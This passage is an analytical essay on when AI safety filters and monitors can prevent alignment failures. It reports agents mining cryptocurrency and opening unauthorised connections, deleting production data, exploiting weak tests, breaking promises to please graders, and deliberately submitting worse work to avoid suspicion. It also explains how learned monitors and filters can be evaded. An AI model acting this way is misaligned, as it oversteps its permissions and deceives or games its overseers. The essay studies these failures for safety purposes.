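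General-purpose tools cause a similar problem. One of Agent-C's sample rules forbids deleting the folder "/root", but an agent with a tool for running code could delete the folder with a script without breaking the rule. ContrAgent's counters cover a single session, so a limit of two transfers still allows twenty over ten sessions.

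## Which alignment failures the guarantees cover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A safety filter does not change what the system pursues, but it can still prevent a resulting failure if four conditions hold:

- A designer can write the failure as a set of states or traces (a trace is a sequence of states and actions).
- The filter can observe how close the system is to that set.
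- The filter's model predicts which actions lead there.
- Some available action avoids it.

The braking car meets all four conditions. Failure means x < 0, sensors measure distance and speed, the braking formula predicts where the car will stop, and full braking is enough as long as v² ≤ 10x. Failures of AI agents often meet only some of them.

### Accidents during exploration

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an accident during the reinforcement learning of a coding agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. They then compared the times of the alerts with the training logs and found that the agent had opened unauthorised network connections and used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its task instructions included neither.

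The connections meet all four conditions. A designer can list the permitted destinations, and a firewall can check each connection's destination and block any that is not on the list. The firewall acts where the effects leave the machine, so it does not have to predict what the agent's code will do. Mining is harder to rule out because it is ordinary computation on a processor, like training. The second condition fails unless something else reveals the mining, as the network traffic did here.

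The developers responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This may make violations rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't happen, the way a correctly configured block outside the agent does.

### Irreversible side effects

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked to. But an instruction in a prompt is only an input to the task policy, which may not follow it.

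A filter between the agent and the cloud provider could have enforced the rule "Never delete production data without approval." The rule describes a set of traces, the filter can read each call, and the agent can avoid the failure by not making the call. The third condition is the weak point. The agent was working in a test environment with an access token that was supposed to have a limited function, but Techzine reports that it carried broad permissions. A filter built on the assumption that the token could not affect production data would have let the call through.

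Designers also cannot list every harmful side effect in advance. Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent always be able to return to earlier states covers unlisted effects, but only if the model includes everything the agent can destroy. A model in which PocketOS's data could be restored from its backups would have represented the deletion as reversible, even though the same call deleted both the data and the backups. Another backup that the agent's credentials could not access would have made the deletion reversible.

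### Misspecified rewards

A filter does not use the reward, so a badly chosen reward does not weaken it. If a designer rewards the car only for speed, the filter still stops it before the wall. The constraint limits the damage a wrong reward can do but does not correct the reward.

Developers often reward coding agents for passing tests. *Let It Flow* warns that weak tests let flawed programs earn reward, so the agent learns to exploit the tests instead of solving the task. Even some of the expert demonstrations used to train ROME passed their tests despite logical errors. A filter can stop an agent from editing the tests, because editing is a visible action, but that rule doesn't cover a wrong program that passes unaltered tests. To forbid such programs, someone would have to specify what a correct program does, and could then have written better tests. The first condition therefore fails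 for the same reason the reward was wrong, which is that no one fully specified correct behavior.

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac accept this division of labour. They treat people's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as constraints that filters enforce, and people's values as the objective, which other methods handle.

### Gaming a learned cost model

When developers cannot define a harm precisely, they may train a cost model to score it, as in Safe RLHF. The constraint then applies to the score, so a harmful output with a low score still satisfies it.

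In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models aim for whatever is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

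The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training another model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader, raising the average shift in its behaviour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

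These graders assigned rewards, but a cost model is also a grader. A model that has learned to track its grader could learn to produce harmful text that the cost model scores as safe. The second condition then fails because the algorithm observes only the score. Chittepu and colleagues' held-out safety test would not reveal the problem, since the same cost model scores the held-out responses.

Measuring real outcomes narrows this gap. In Pandya and colleagues' driving task, a policy trained on an AI judge's judgments reached the goal safely in 44.4% of runs, compared with 81.9% for the same kind of policy trained on labels from a controller that had access to the car's true state. The judge made errors without being deceived, but a constraint based on its judgments would have been just as unreliable as if it had been.

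### Goals that generalise badly

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2022 example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so both goals produced the same behaviour. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it.

A shield with a model of the game could keep this agent out of pits, whatever goal it had learned. It would not make the agent collect the coin unless the designer added a rule such as "collect the coin within 200 steps". In a game, that rule can meet all four conditions. In open-ended work, such as giving advice, designers usually cannot write the intended goal as a formula, so the first condition fails. A filter then prevents only those consequences of the wrong goal that someone thought to forbid.

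Learned filters can generalise badly too, as Nakamura and colleagues' did with stiffer bags.

### Deception and manipulation

Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A filter can detect and block the unauthorised access, but it cannot recognise the deception from the solution alone, because an honest attempt could have produced the same one. The second condition fails because the two cases differ only in what the model knew.

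The same condition fails for many harms to people. *Human-AI Safety* counts psychological harm as a failure, but a chatbot cannot observe a person's inner state. The paper's theorem therefore covers an inferred failure set, the situations in which the AI judges that harm may have occurred, and excludes harms the AI does not recognise. The system never enters this set if the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback policy will stay safe and the fallback is safe at the start. This holds for any task policy and any human behaviour within assumed limits.

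The limits on human behaviour are part of the model, so they fall under the third condition. Like any bound on disturbances, they can be too narrow or too wide. When Pandya and colleagues' guardrail advised an ordinary simulated driver, failures fell by more than half. With a driver who followed only urgent advice, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guardrail tried to persuade this second driver by stressing the danger and writing in capital letters. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that malicious developers could manipulate people by using the same kind of reasoning about how they respond.

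### Does the agent's intent matter?

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts stated which systems the models were allowed to attack.

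Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After further tests, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run from the most serious case with clearer evidence, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

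Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. This supports the main argument for filters, since a working block on outside connections stops a reckless model as well as a mistaken one. But the block was missing, so the assumptions about the environment were wrong, which is the kind of error that critics of formal guarantees expect.

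What a filter observes also matters. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Pandya and colleagues tested the claim that a filter works with any task policy by placing one guardrail, without retraining it, around three language models of different sizes. Of the guardrails they compared, this one gave each model the highest rate of safe arrivals, but it still missed many dangerous actions.

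### Who checks the model and the specification?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more general scheme, in which a verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a world model and a safety specification. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal methods as one approach among several but would rather see developers analyse specific threats directly. The talk also criticises a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers such a proof far beyond current biology.

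Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, it could reject a viral sequence unless it can clearly rule out that any of the viral proteins would help the virus enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a filter that assumes weak brakes slows down a car with good brakes. Ammann would add a monitor that switches to a backup controller when observations differ from the model's predictions.

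The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. One critic overlooked this when replying below the post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A better objection is that the monitor may react too late. The car's weak brakes can be detected only when it is already braking fully, and PocketOS lost its data in a single call.

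Ammann concedes that the approach does not try to give an AI system the right goals, and that it does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, where it can also limit manipulation without a model of human psychology. If the verifier accepts only a solution that is provably the unique correct one, the AI can either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. With 1,000 acceptable solutions, the choice could convey about 10 bits, and a chat reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could convey about 1,660 bits.

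Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that language models could supply some of the missing specifications. They showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI told a child to microwave popcorn in a covered bowl, and GPT-4's output included the concern that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. However, such a specification is a learned judgment, so an agent can game it like any other learned cost function.

Learned filters also weaken the claim that the task policy's aims do not matter. Suppose a filter lets through one unsafe action in 1,000, at random. A policy that proposes an unsafe action once in 100 tasks will get one through about once in 100,000 tasks. A policy that is trying to cause harm and can retry after each refusal will need about 1,000 attempts on average, though it may need only one if it can predict the filter's errors. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned components to limit filters to statistical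 assurances for the foreseeable future.
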